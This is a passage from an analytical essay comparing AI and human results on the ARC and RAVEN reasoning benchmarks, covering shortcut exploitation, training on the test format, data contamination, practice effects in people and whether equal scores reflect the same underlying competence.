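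In *RAVEN*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) generated 70,000 such puzzles, each with eight answer options. They trained neural networks on 42,000 puzzles and tested them on another 14,000. College students, who had first practised on simpler puzzles, solved 84.41% of a sample, and the best network solved 59.56%. Later that year, *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) reported that a network called CoPINet had exceeded the human score, with 91.42%. CoPINet worked partly by comparing the answer options with one another.

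In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021) found that many RAVEN puzzles could be solved from the answer options alone. RAVEN's generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the correct one. If the correct answer was a large black triangle, the wrong options might include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black circle. Most of the options were then large, most were black and most were triangles, so a solver could find the answer by picking the figure with the most common value of every attribute, without looking at the puzzle. When Hu and colleagues trained CoPINet on the options alone, it scored above 90%.

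In their corrected set, I-RAVEN, the generator changes one attribute of the correct answer to get a second option, changes another attribute of both to get four, and changes a third attribute of all four to get eight. Each value of these attributes then appears in exactly four options, so there is no majority to follow. Networks that saw only the options fell to about chance (12.5%), and CoPINet, given the full puzzle, scored 46.1%. Testing on unseen puzzles from the original set could not expose the shortcut, because it worked on those puzzles too.

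Other networks soon did well on the corrected puzzles too. Wu, Dong and colleagues reported 95% accuracy in *The Scattering Compositional Learner* (2020). That score is better evidence of rule-finding, but the network had still trained on tens of thousands of puzzles from the same generator.

In *Measuring Abstract Reasoning in Neural Networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained a network on matrix puzzles. It solved 62.6% of new puzzles from the same distribution, but only 17.2% of puzzles that followed the same kinds of rule with attribute values, such as shades or sizes, outside the training range. The researchers also tested people informally. Those with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while newcomers often failed, so human performance also depended on practice.

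### Generated puzzles and training during the test

ARC's puzzles were written by hand, so competitors had few to train on, and researchers responded by generating more. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) had language models rework and combine about 160 hand-written puzzle programs into hundreds of thousands of new puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop that an AI company could run on a larger scale. A model writes puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of rounds, a new test puzzle would probably resemble something the model had already solved.

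Competitors also keep training their systems during the test, a method called test-time training. Given three example pairs, a system can set one aside as a practice question and adjust its network until it gets the right answer from the other two. Using each pair in turn gives three exercises. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each exercise, and swapping the nine colours other than black gives 9! = 362,880 variants of each version. Three examples can therefore supply more than 8.7 million exercises, though systems use only a small fraction of them.

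The extra exercises teach the network that a rule should still work when someone turns or recolours the whole puzzle, but they add no new facts about the hidden rule. The developers chose to supply that prior, while people seem to come to the test with it already.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 53% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set with an eight-billion-parameter model. Combined with a program-writing system, the model scored 61.9%, slightly above the 60.2% that online workers averaged with two attempts. Systems of this type also did best on the hidden puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the best result in the 2024 competition was 53.5%, compared with about 20% for the 2020 winner, which searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The 2025 winner, a team from Nvidia, used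 generated puzzles and test-time training to score 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

Companies have also trained commercial models on ARC. ARC Prize tested a version of o3 in late 2024, and OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training, so this was allowed, but o3's score does not show how it would have done on an unfamiliar format. The human participants, by contrast, had usually received only a short introduction.

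### An unexplained colour code

Some evidence of such training came from a model's reasoning. When ARC Prize tests a language model on grid puzzles, it sends the grids as numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while working on a puzzle. Those are the colours ARC's software displays for 3 and 6.

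This is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the model had assigned ten colour names to the ten digits at random, it would have had about a 1% chance (1/10 × 1/9) of getting both right. It also hadn't used the most familiar alternative, the standard colour codes for computer terminals, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. *ARC Prize 2025* concludes that ARC data are represented in the model well enough for it to recognise the format from the numbers alone.

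The remark does not show that the model had seen any hidden puzzle. ARC's public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with many articles and programs that use the colours, so a company collecting large amounts of web text would pick up the colour code without trying. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that the models were overfitting to its first two benchmarks "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell". It could not say how much this had raised the models' scores.

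Knowing the colour code doesn't directly help a model with a new rule, but it is evidence that the model has probably also absorbed many worked solutions, from which it would learn which rules tend to appear in ARC. ARC Prize could estimate the effect by giving models and people the same new puzzles in an unfamiliar layout, such as one with triangular cells. If the models' scores fell much more than people's, familiarity with the format would be a likely reason.

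### Small networks that only do ARC

A few researchers have built networks that train on almost nothing except ARC. These networks score far below the leading models of late 2026, but they show how high a system can score without any wider ability.

| Network | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
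| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| ARC Tiny Transformer | 50 million | 47.75% | – |

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that drafts an answer and then repeatedly revises it. On the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it outscored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 37.0%, and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, which solved 15.8%. Unlike the small network, those two models could also write essays and computer programs.

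Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for ARC, Sudoku and mazes, so no single trained network could do all the puzzles in the study. The design that did best on hard Sudokus, with 87.4%, solved none of the mazes.

The network even needs an identification number for each ARC puzzle, a feature it inherited from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* explains that, at test time, that model receives the input grid and the puzzle's number but none of the example pairs. It has trained on those pairs beforehand with the same number attached, and has to associate the rule with that number. The network therefore has to be trained again before it can attempt a new puzzle.

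In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) changed the number that tells the model which puzzle it is solving. A public copy of the Tiny Recursive Model solved 40% of the puzzles with the right numbers and none with blank or random ones. The researchers compare the model to a lookup table that stores a program for each puzzle. Its score also depended on solving 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and choosing the most common answer. When it gave one answer to the unaltered puzzle, it scored 29.25%, which is 10.75 percentage points lower.

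The networks never see the hidden output grids, so they are not memorising the answers. The full Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles. It solved 41% of the 400 evaluation puzzles when trained on their example pairs and 560 other puzzles, and still solved 31% when ARC Prize retrained it on those example pairs alone. Most of its ability thus came from training on the test puzzles' own examples, which people are also given.

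Other results point to learning during the test. *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, by N8python, reports that a plain transformer, the type of network behind most language models, solved 9% of the puzzles before test-time training. It reached the 47.75% in the table with training on the test puzzles' examples and 128 candidate answers. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by a developer who writes as mvakde, describes another small transformer that matched the Tiny Recursive Model after an hour and a half on one graphics card. The same network scored 20% when trained on each puzzle separately, so practice on the other puzzles more than doubled its score.

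The Tiny Recursive Model and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model both solve more than 40% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after training on about a thousand, which is surprisingly good by Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. They are also among the narrowest systems tested on ARC, so a machine can evidently learn one kind of task efficiently without being able to learn many kinds. None of the small networks in the table reached the average human score, but the 2026 competition winners, which were also specialised systems, easily exceeded it.

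### Practice and coaching in people

People also get better at reasoning tests with practice. *Retesting in Selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of cognitive tests with more than 134,000 participants. Taking a test again raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations on average, or about four points on the usual IQ scale. That is enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to roughly the 60th. The gains were larger when people retook the identical test or had coaching in between.

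These gains are small compared with the changes in networks' scores after training, but the networks trained on 42,000 puzzles, while most participants had taken the test just once before. A fair comparison of practice effects would need people who had spent months on puzzles from one generator, and their scores on those puzzles might rise a great deal.

Higher scores after practice may not mean that people have become better at reasoning in general. *Score Gains on g-Loaded Tests* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) reports that people who retook IQ tests gained least on the parts that correlate most closely with *g*, the general factor. In a group of South African students, coaching on Raven's matrices raised scores but made them a poorer measure of *g*. The researchers took this to mean that people had learned skills specific to the tests.

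Klauer and Phye (2008) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Inductive Reasoning*, a review of 74 experiments with almost 3,600 children. Klauer's own training programme taught the children to look systematically for similarities and differences. Their scores on intelligence tests rose by about half a standard deviation, and their learning of school subjects improved somewhat more. If that result holds up, teaching people to look for rules can help them well beyond the test, though the reviewers had an interest in the programme's success.

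The two findings are consistent if the benefit depends on what people practise. Learning how matrix items work may help only with those items, but people who learn a general way to compare things may also get better at many other tasks. The same could be true of machines, so evidence that a model has practised on ARC-like puzzles does not show whether the practice made it better at anything else.

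ARC's human baselines contain some practice too. *ARC-AGI-3* compares an unprepared model to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time, but this comparison fits only a participant's first game. People tried about nine games per session. By the ninth, they knew that each game's first level was a tutorial and that later levels would combine its rules. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, the average participant attempted about 33 test grids. Comparing people's early and late results would show how much this practice affected their performance.

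### Rising scores across generations

Scores on Raven's matrices have also risen over decades, an example of the Flynn effect. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations*, James Flynn (1987) compared the results of young Dutch men tested for military service. In 1952, 31% solved more than 24 of the 40 items. Thirty years later, 82% did. The gain was equivalent to about 20 IQ points, so an average conscript of 1982 would have outscored about nine in ten of those tested in 1952.

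*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combines results from almost four million people in 31 countries. Scores on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material rose by about 0.41 IQ points a year, roughly twice as fast as scores on tests of acquired knowledge. One would expect the opposite if schooling and culture did not affect reasoning tests.

Genetic change is too slow to explain such a rapid rise. *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) adds direct evidence from Norway. Scores there rose for decades and then fell, and both trends appeared among brothers in the same families.

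Flynn did not believe that the Dutch had become so much more intelligent in thirty years, since such a change, he argued, would have produced an obvious flowering of science and culture. He concluded that the tests measured something only weakly linked to intelligence. Later he suggested that people had become used to classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases. Fox and Mitchum (2013), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on "Culture-Free" Tests*, similarly propose that later generations more readily match figures that look different but play the same part in a pattern, which would be a change in their priors.

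Flynn's reasoning resembles the doubts about AI scores on ARC. In both cases, scores rose quickly, exposure to relevant material is a likely cause, and it is unclear how far the gains extend beyond the test. Anyone who discounts the AI gains for this reason should also be willing to discount part of the rise in human scores.

Because of the Flynn effect, a human baseline also describes only one generation. A machine that matched the average conscript of 1952 would have scored far below the average in 1982. All the human figures for ARC come from the 2020s, mostly from people who had grown up with screens and computer games. Their grandparents might have scored much lower at the same age.

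### Evolution and childhood as training

A defender of AI systems can also argue that no human participant is untrained. Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and by adulthood a person has spent years watching objects move, block one another and fall. On this view, training a model on millions of puzzles only substitutes for experience that people already have.

Anthony Zador (2019) argues in *A Critique of Pure Learning and What Artificial Neural Networks Can Learn from Animal Brains* that animals do so much so soon after birth that most of their behaviour must come from innate wiring rather than clever learning. A machine that starts from random settings has to learn what evolution gave the animal.

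One reply is that the human genome is too small to hold much training, but it has ample room for something that helps solve puzzles, even though it could not store a library of them. It has about three billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. DeepSeek R1 would take up nearly 900 times as much at one byte per parameter, but the seven million parameters of the Tiny Recursive Model fit into 28 megabytes.

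Estimates of childhood experience depend on what one counts. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) estimate that a child encounters under 100 million words by the age of 13, while large language models train on trillions. The AI researcher Yann LeCun instead counts visual data. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the eyes send the brain 20 megabytes a second, has received about 10^15 bytes, about fifty times the text used to train a large model. But much of that data is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to reason, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of a child's useful experience.

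A better reply is that the kind of experience matters. ARC's designers allow everyone core knowledge of objects, number and space, whether it comes from evolution, childhood or training. They object to practice on the test format, and neither evolution nor an ordinary childhood gives people much practice with coloured grids that follow a hidden rule. But children do play with jigsaws, building blocks and computer games, which, like ARC, were designed for human minds. General preparation and practice on the test format therefore do differ, but only in degree.

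How much practice and training matter depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can now solve unfamiliar grid puzzles can ignore how it learned to. Someone who claims that it learns as efficiently as people has to count its training, and also people's evolution and upbringing. Chollet's formula divides by priors and experience, but nobody can measure either for a person, so the comparison can't be exact.

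### Hidden sets and the results of 2026

ARC Prize guards against prepared systems mainly by keeping its test puzzles private. This stops a system from learning the answers in advance but does little to prevent other kinds of preparation, as the 2026 competition shows. The winner scored 91.25% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a system built for that competition. Since nobody outside ARC Prize had seen the puzzles, the system must have worked out rules it hadn't met in that exact form. But the competition allowed years of preparation for the format, so the score is weak evidence of how well the system would do on other kinds of problem.

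For ARC-AGI-3, the designers also tried to make the hidden games different in kind from the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The hidden games use a wider range of mechanics, few of which appear in the public games, so a developer who studies only the public games should gain little.

This was meant to prevent two kinds of overfitting that *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes. Task-specific overfitting is preparation for particular games, such as writing a program that replays recorded solutions. Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training on thousands of imitations. Hidden games of a different kind almost completely prevent task-specific overfitting, but they only make domain-specific overfitting harder, because a company can employ its own game designers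 and generate mechanics that the public set lacks.

At first the games did seem to be outside the models' training. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on them and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 recorded games, found that one cause of failure was mistaking a new game for one from the training data. Familiarity with earlier games can lower a score when the new ones differ, as it did for the players who went straight to the princess.

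By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed the semi-private games. Leaked answers probably don't explain this. ARC Prize sends the semi-private games through companies' systems, which creates a small risk of leaks, but the fully private games leave its control only for competitions, and an offline system still scored 72.56% on them in the 2026 competition. Training on games also doesn't explain all of the improvement, since OpenAI had nearly tripled an earlier model's score on the public games by changing two memory settings.

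Memory can't account for all of the rise in scores either, because they also rose sharply with the Standard harness. GPT-6 Astra's notes suggest that it was working out rules as it played. In one game, ARC Prize found that the model had invented a shorthand for the lengths of several moving parts, the controls that changed them and the order in which to use them. These notes describe the game it was playing, as one would hope from a solver that was learning, but they would look much the same if the model had practised on many games with similar mechanisms.

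In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability is. OpenAI could help answer it by disclosing how many imitations of ARC-AGI-3, if any, its training included. ARC Prize's official leaderboard is meant for systems without special preparation, but ARC Prize cannot inspect a company's training data. The same uncertainty affects smaller systems. Frieder trained no network on the test games, but one selected submission in each competition track used a model improved by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour.

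Release dates offer a partial check on the effect of training, because a model can't have trained on a format that didn't yet exist. mvakde points out that models lost nearly all their ARC-AGI-1 progress when ARC-AGI-2 appeared, and argues that they had learned to solve ARC puzzles rather than to reason in general. The same thing happened with ARC-AGI-3. Both drops are consistent with that view, but the new versions were also harder for people, and their designers knew where current models were weak. On ARC-AGI-3, the official harness lowered scores further by discarding the models' reasoning.

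GPT-6 Astra came out more than five months after ARC-AGI-3, so its score doesn't show how it would have done on the day the benchmark was released. ARC Prize is now considering what its next benchmark should test. It could run late-2026 models on that benchmark before their developers have seen it, using the models' usual memory settings, and give the same tasks to people who have never taken an ARC test.

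## The answer and the rule: when equal scores hide different solutions

Two solvers can have the same ARC score even if one found the rule the puzzle's author intended and the other found a different rule that happened to give the same answer. A solver can also find the right rule and still get no credit because of a slip.

### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers need the same distinction when comparing people with machines.

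He takes his examples from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know that things fall but lack the motor control to show it. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar, which is stronger evidence than his failure to speak that he lacked the ability for language.

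Firestone recommends making comparisons fair by giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. One image-recognition network, which had to choose from a fixed list of labels, gave a pattern of bars and swirls the seemingly absurd label "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from the same kind of list, they picked the network's labels more often than chance would predict. Other differences remained under fair conditions. For example, networks of that period could hardly tell whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial.

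Test conditions caused a more recent failure on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored far higher once it could keep its earlier reasoning. The opposite happened on the original RAVEN puzzles, where CoPINet succeeded because the answer options revealed the solution.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, observe that researchers tend to doubt language models' successes more readily than their failures. In one study they describe, people did better than the models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as people.

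### Ten puzzles for each concept

A solver that gets one counting puzzle right may not have counted, so *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "count", "inside and outside" and "same and different". In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape, and in another, only the lines that point the same way. Each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 30 per concept and 480 in total. A rule that happens to work for only one puzzle can therefore account for at most a tenth of the score for a concept.

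The researchers tested 415 people, the program that had won the 2020 ARC competition, and GPT-4, with three attempts at each grid.

| | Average over concepts | Lowest concept | Highest concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 83% | 97% |
| 2020 competition winner | 51% | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 19% | 3% | 33% |

The human scores varied little between concepts, while the competition program did well on some and badly on others. But the human average describes people who were making an effort, because Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 67 of the original 482 participants, mostly for giving empty or meaningless explanations of their answers. The average was also much lower, at 73%, when only the first attempt counted.

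Grouping puzzles by concept does not stop a solver from finding a different unintended rule that happens to work for each puzzle. More test grids per puzzle would help expose such rules. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

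If the model had a 63% chance on every grid, independently of the others, it would solve all ten about 1% of the time. The actual 23% suggests that it had the right rule for many puzzles and an incomplete or wrong one for others. Some failures may be slips, since a solver that knows the rule but gets one grid in twenty wrong would solve all ten only 60% of the time. Giving people the same ten grids would show how much slips matter. Qwen3.5-27B is a fairly small model that anyone can download, so the leading commercial models would probably do better.

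Mondorf and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity across puzzles after it had read the examples. For each puzzle, they took a second that used the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, and a third that used a different one. In the layer with the clearest pattern, activity on the first puzzle was more similar to activity on the second than on the third 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model therefore seems to represent operations in a way that carries over between puzzles, but the researchers have not shown that it uses these representations to find its answers.

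### Asking for the rule

Beger and colleagues asked models to state their rules along with their answers to the ConceptARC puzzles. For people's rules, they used unpublished descriptions from the 2023 study. They sorted the rules by whether they matched what the puzzle's author intended, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or were wrong. When four of the researchers sorted the same 192 rules separately, each pair agreed on about 85% of them.

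In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and a human participant gave that as the rule. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the least common colour numbers, put them in order and took the second smallest. Its rule fitted every example and gave the right answer, but it didn't use the middle position.

The table shows the rules behind correct answers. The models received digits and could run Python code, while people saw images.

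| | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended or wrong rule | Rule missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 27.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 18.6% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 7.3% | 18.8% |

By this measure, o3's correct answers were based on an unintended or wrong rule nearly four times as often as people's were. The size of the gap is uncertain because some of the human rules were missing or unclear (last column). If all of those were unintended, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. But only 9% of the human rules that the researchers could classify were unintended or wrong, so the true figure is probably much closer to 9% than to 26%.

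Accuracy overstated how often o3 found the intended rule when the puzzles were given as digits, and understated it when they were given as images. With digits, o3 answered 76% of the puzzles correctly and stated the intended rule for about 57%. With images, it answered 29% correctly and stated the intended rule for about 40%. The rule percentages include puzzles that o3 answered incorrectly. The gap between the two formats was about 46 percentage points for answers but only 17 for rules. In many of the image puzzles, o3 understood what to do but misread the picture. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had already reported that GPT-4 did substantially worse on ConceptARC with images than with text.

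A stated rule is only indirect evidence of how a solver reached its answer. The models' rules matched the grids they produced in more than 90% of cases, but a model could reach an answer one way and state a different rule that fits it. People, too, can describe their reasoning as neater than it was. The models' rules also varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 of the test grids three times, its rules fell into the same group all three times for only about 55% of the grids.

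Nobody knows whether people would use similar shortcuts if they had to work with digits. Beger and colleagues tested how much a newer model, GPT-5.2, depended on the digits by replacing each one with a symbol such as & or @, which leaves the puzzle itself unchanged. Averaged over two runs, the model's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and from 23% to 15% on those of ARC-AGI-2. Some of its success therefore depended on the usual digits, either because it used them in its rules or because its training had included ARC puzzles in that format. Rows of unfamiliar symbols may also be harder for a language model to keep track of.

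### Stating a rule and applying it

Early language models sometimes found a good rule and then could not follow it. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, had GPT-4 propose rules, checked them against the examples with a computer program, and let the model revise the best one. In one set of tasks, GPT-4 had to learn from 14 examples how to translate made-up commands into sequences of actions. Its rules solved more than 80% of these tasks when a program applied them, but almost none when GPT-4 applied them itself.

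Qiu and colleagues found this puzzling because people can usually use a rule once they have worked it out. People sometimes fail in the same way, though rarely so completely. For example, some children stated the pattern of a letter series but then filled in the wrong letters.

Later models make this mistake much less often when they work with text. The results from Beger and colleagues imply that when the puzzles were presented as digits, o3 stated the intended rule but gave a wrong grid for about 2% of them, compared with about 13% for Claude Sonnet 4. When the puzzles were presented as images, o3 still made the mistake on about 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rarely misapplied the rules of the DiG-bench text games once it knew them.

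*PotARCin* tests whether a model can use a puzzle's rule for more than producing the test grid. For each puzzle, the model has to write the rule as a program, judge whether new examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, five models from 2026 got between 63% and 89% of the ordinary test grids right, but passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

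Part of this drop comes from requiring five correct answers, since a solver with an independent 90% chance on each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. The extra tests also showed a difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had similar accuracy on the ordinary grids. Gemini passed all five tests on 58% of the puzzles and Claude on 38%.

The paper also concludes that models frequently contradict rules they have stated correctly. It bases this on cases where a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong. The program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time. A correct program should disagree with a wrong answer, so this figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Each test also began a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again without seeing its program, whereas GPT-4 could see its own rule in the 2023 study. The *PotARCin*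 results are better evidence that a model which finds a rule once may not find it the next time. How people would do on the five tests is unknown, because the researchers checked only that colleagues could solve the ordinary version of their new puzzles.

### Thinking aloud in unfamiliar games

People who describe a rule after solving a puzzle may leave out their false starts. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, an October 2026 study, records what people said while they played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Participants had to win a practice game within ten minutes to continue. They had up to an hour for each game, and a message reminded them to keep talking if they fell silent for about ten seconds. The researchers kept 144 winning runs by 64 people and compared them with 250 published runs by AI models, including 150 runs that used more elaborate harnesses.

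Half of the human runs included a vague but useful description, compared with 17 of 119 successful model runs (14.3%). One player noted that an enemy was following their path, and the player planned to lead it on a detour without working out how far behind it moved. In the same game, one model listed the five rows that a patrolling enemy visited and noted that it returned after eight moves.

The software around the models probably explains part of this difference. The 119 runs came from three harnesses, and 69 of the runs used the two that have the model write the game's rules as a program. A program needs exact numbers, so these harnesses push models to be more precise than people need to be when talking aloud.

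The researchers also looked at why players made their moves. Open-ended exploration, or trying something unfamiliar without a particular idea to test, made up 40.6% of people's information-seeking actions and 10.7% of the models'. Both groups spent about 49% of these actions testing a specific idea. However, the researchers put 35.5% of the models' information-seeking actions in a mixed category, compared with only 0.1% of people's. If most of the mixed actions included some open-ended exploration, the models explored in this way about as much as people did.

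In other respects, people and models were similar. Both had about seven failed plans per run and recovered from roughly nine in ten of them. About a quarter of the human runs and a fifth of the model runs included an analogy with something outside the game. One person took an object for a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, and a model compared another game to peg solitaire. But people made far more slips, such as clicking just outside a button, with 136 against the models' 7.

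The researchers recorded 15 false beliefs about the rules in the human runs and 593 in the model runs. These totals do not show that the models were wrong more often, because people do not say everything they think, whereas a model's assumptions are written down in its notes and code. People and models each corrected about three quarters of their recorded false beliefs.

The study kept only winning human runs, so it provides little evidence about people who gave up or ran out of time. They may have explored more aimlessly or held on to a wrong idea for longer. Instructions to talk in detail may also have changed how people played. The paper calls its comparisons descriptive because the systems differed in their models, their computing budgets and how much of their reasoning was public.

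GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the annotation, although some of the model runs were its own. It wrote the code that detected when a rule took effect, judged when players had understood a rule, and classified the purpose of their actions. The researchers checked a sample of each and found three errors in 100 judgements about understanding, and none in 30 detections or 30 classifications. These are good results, but the samples are small, and 30 correct out of 30 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. The paper reports no such check for the label "vague but useful".

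The study also illustrates that a solver's words may reveal little about its competence. GPT-6 Astra finished all 25 games with the Provider Adapter, although its public records showed that it had understood only 41% of the rules it encountered. It finished only 12 games with the Standard harness, although the records showed that it had understood 78% of the rules.

### Comparing mistakes

Mistakes are another way to tell apart solvers with similar scores. If two solvers each get 80% of the puzzles right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the puzzles (0.8² + 0.2²). Vision researchers allow for this with the measure

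κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

which is 0 if the solvers' mistakes coincide no more than chance predicts, and 1 if they always coincide. H-ARC's released attempts would allow researchers to compare people with current models in this way, puzzle by puzzle.

Beger and colleagues found no significant correlation between how hard a concept was for people and how hard it was for models. With one attempt, people scored 89% on puzzles about cleaning up a pattern, their best result for any concept, while o3 scored 47%, its worst, when the grids were given as digits. On counting puzzles, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%. Cleaning up a pattern requires reproducing nearly the whole grid without the stray cells, while the answer to a counting puzzle is often a single short row. A longer answer gives a model more chances to get a cell wrong.

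The newer puzzles from Mondorf and colleagues fit this explanation. Their counting puzzles usually require the solver to draw the count as stripes over the original grid, and Qwen3.5-27B scored lowest on the counting concept, at 33%. Some of its trouble may therefore have come from drawing the answer rather than from counting, though the two studies used different models and different puzzles.

*PotARCin* used H-ARC's wrong answers to test whether models could recognise human mistakes. The five models accepted between 8% and 31% of these answers as correct. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all missed human mistakes more often than any of the computer-made errors, such as a patch in the wrong colour. One likely reason is that people often apply a rule close to the right one, which produces a plausible grid. Some of these grids may follow another rule that fits the examples. The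 result doesn't show that models make the same mistakes as people.

### When a different route matters

Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model can be competent without solving problems as people do, as long as its method is robust and general. They call the assumption that only human methods count "mechanistic chauvinism". A model that has learned a general method of addition can add even if people use another method, but one that has memorised a large table of sums cannot, because it fails on any sum outside the table.

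This is a sensible standard, and some of the shortcuts in ARC puzzles fail it. Claude's rule about the second-smallest colour number would break if someone renumbered the colours. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That rule would fail if a sparse shape lay on top, but it worked for the examples and all three test grids, so even a perfect score would not have revealed the problem.

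Other unintended rules are better than the label suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, defined the outside of a shape as the empty cells connected to the edge of the grid, which is sound even if people would seldom put it that way. But its rule removed only the cells next to that area, so it would have left the middle of a thick object in place.

Competence should therefore be tested by trying the solver's rule and the puzzle author's rule on grids where they give different answers, not by checking whether the rules match. That takes more than one or three test grids per puzzle, and some of the grids should have new colours, sizes and arrangements. Similarity to people matters for other purposes. Beger and colleagues argue that an AI system needs to grasp human concepts to explain its reasoning and work well with people.

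Even a rule that works on every new grid may come from a system as narrow as the small networks trained only on ARC. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network of about 18 million parameters on 24 examples of each puzzle. It solved all ten test grids in 58% of the puzzles, more than twice the share that the best language model they tested solved after seeing the usual three examples.

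## Generality: can a human baseline support the claim?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its headline results included 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether the model met the definition. ARC Prize, which ran the test, did not conclude from the score that OpenAI had reached AGI.

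An argument from a human baseline to general ability needs several steps:

1. The tasks are new to the solver.
2. Success takes an ability to learn new rules.
3. People who have more of this ability also tend to do better at other mental tasks.
4. The same link holds in machines.
5. So a machine that reaches the human baseline is generally capable.

Brockman did not need this argument, because the model had also done well in mathematics, programming and other fields. But anyone who treats the human score on ARC as the threshold for AGI needs a similar one.

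### New games and new rules

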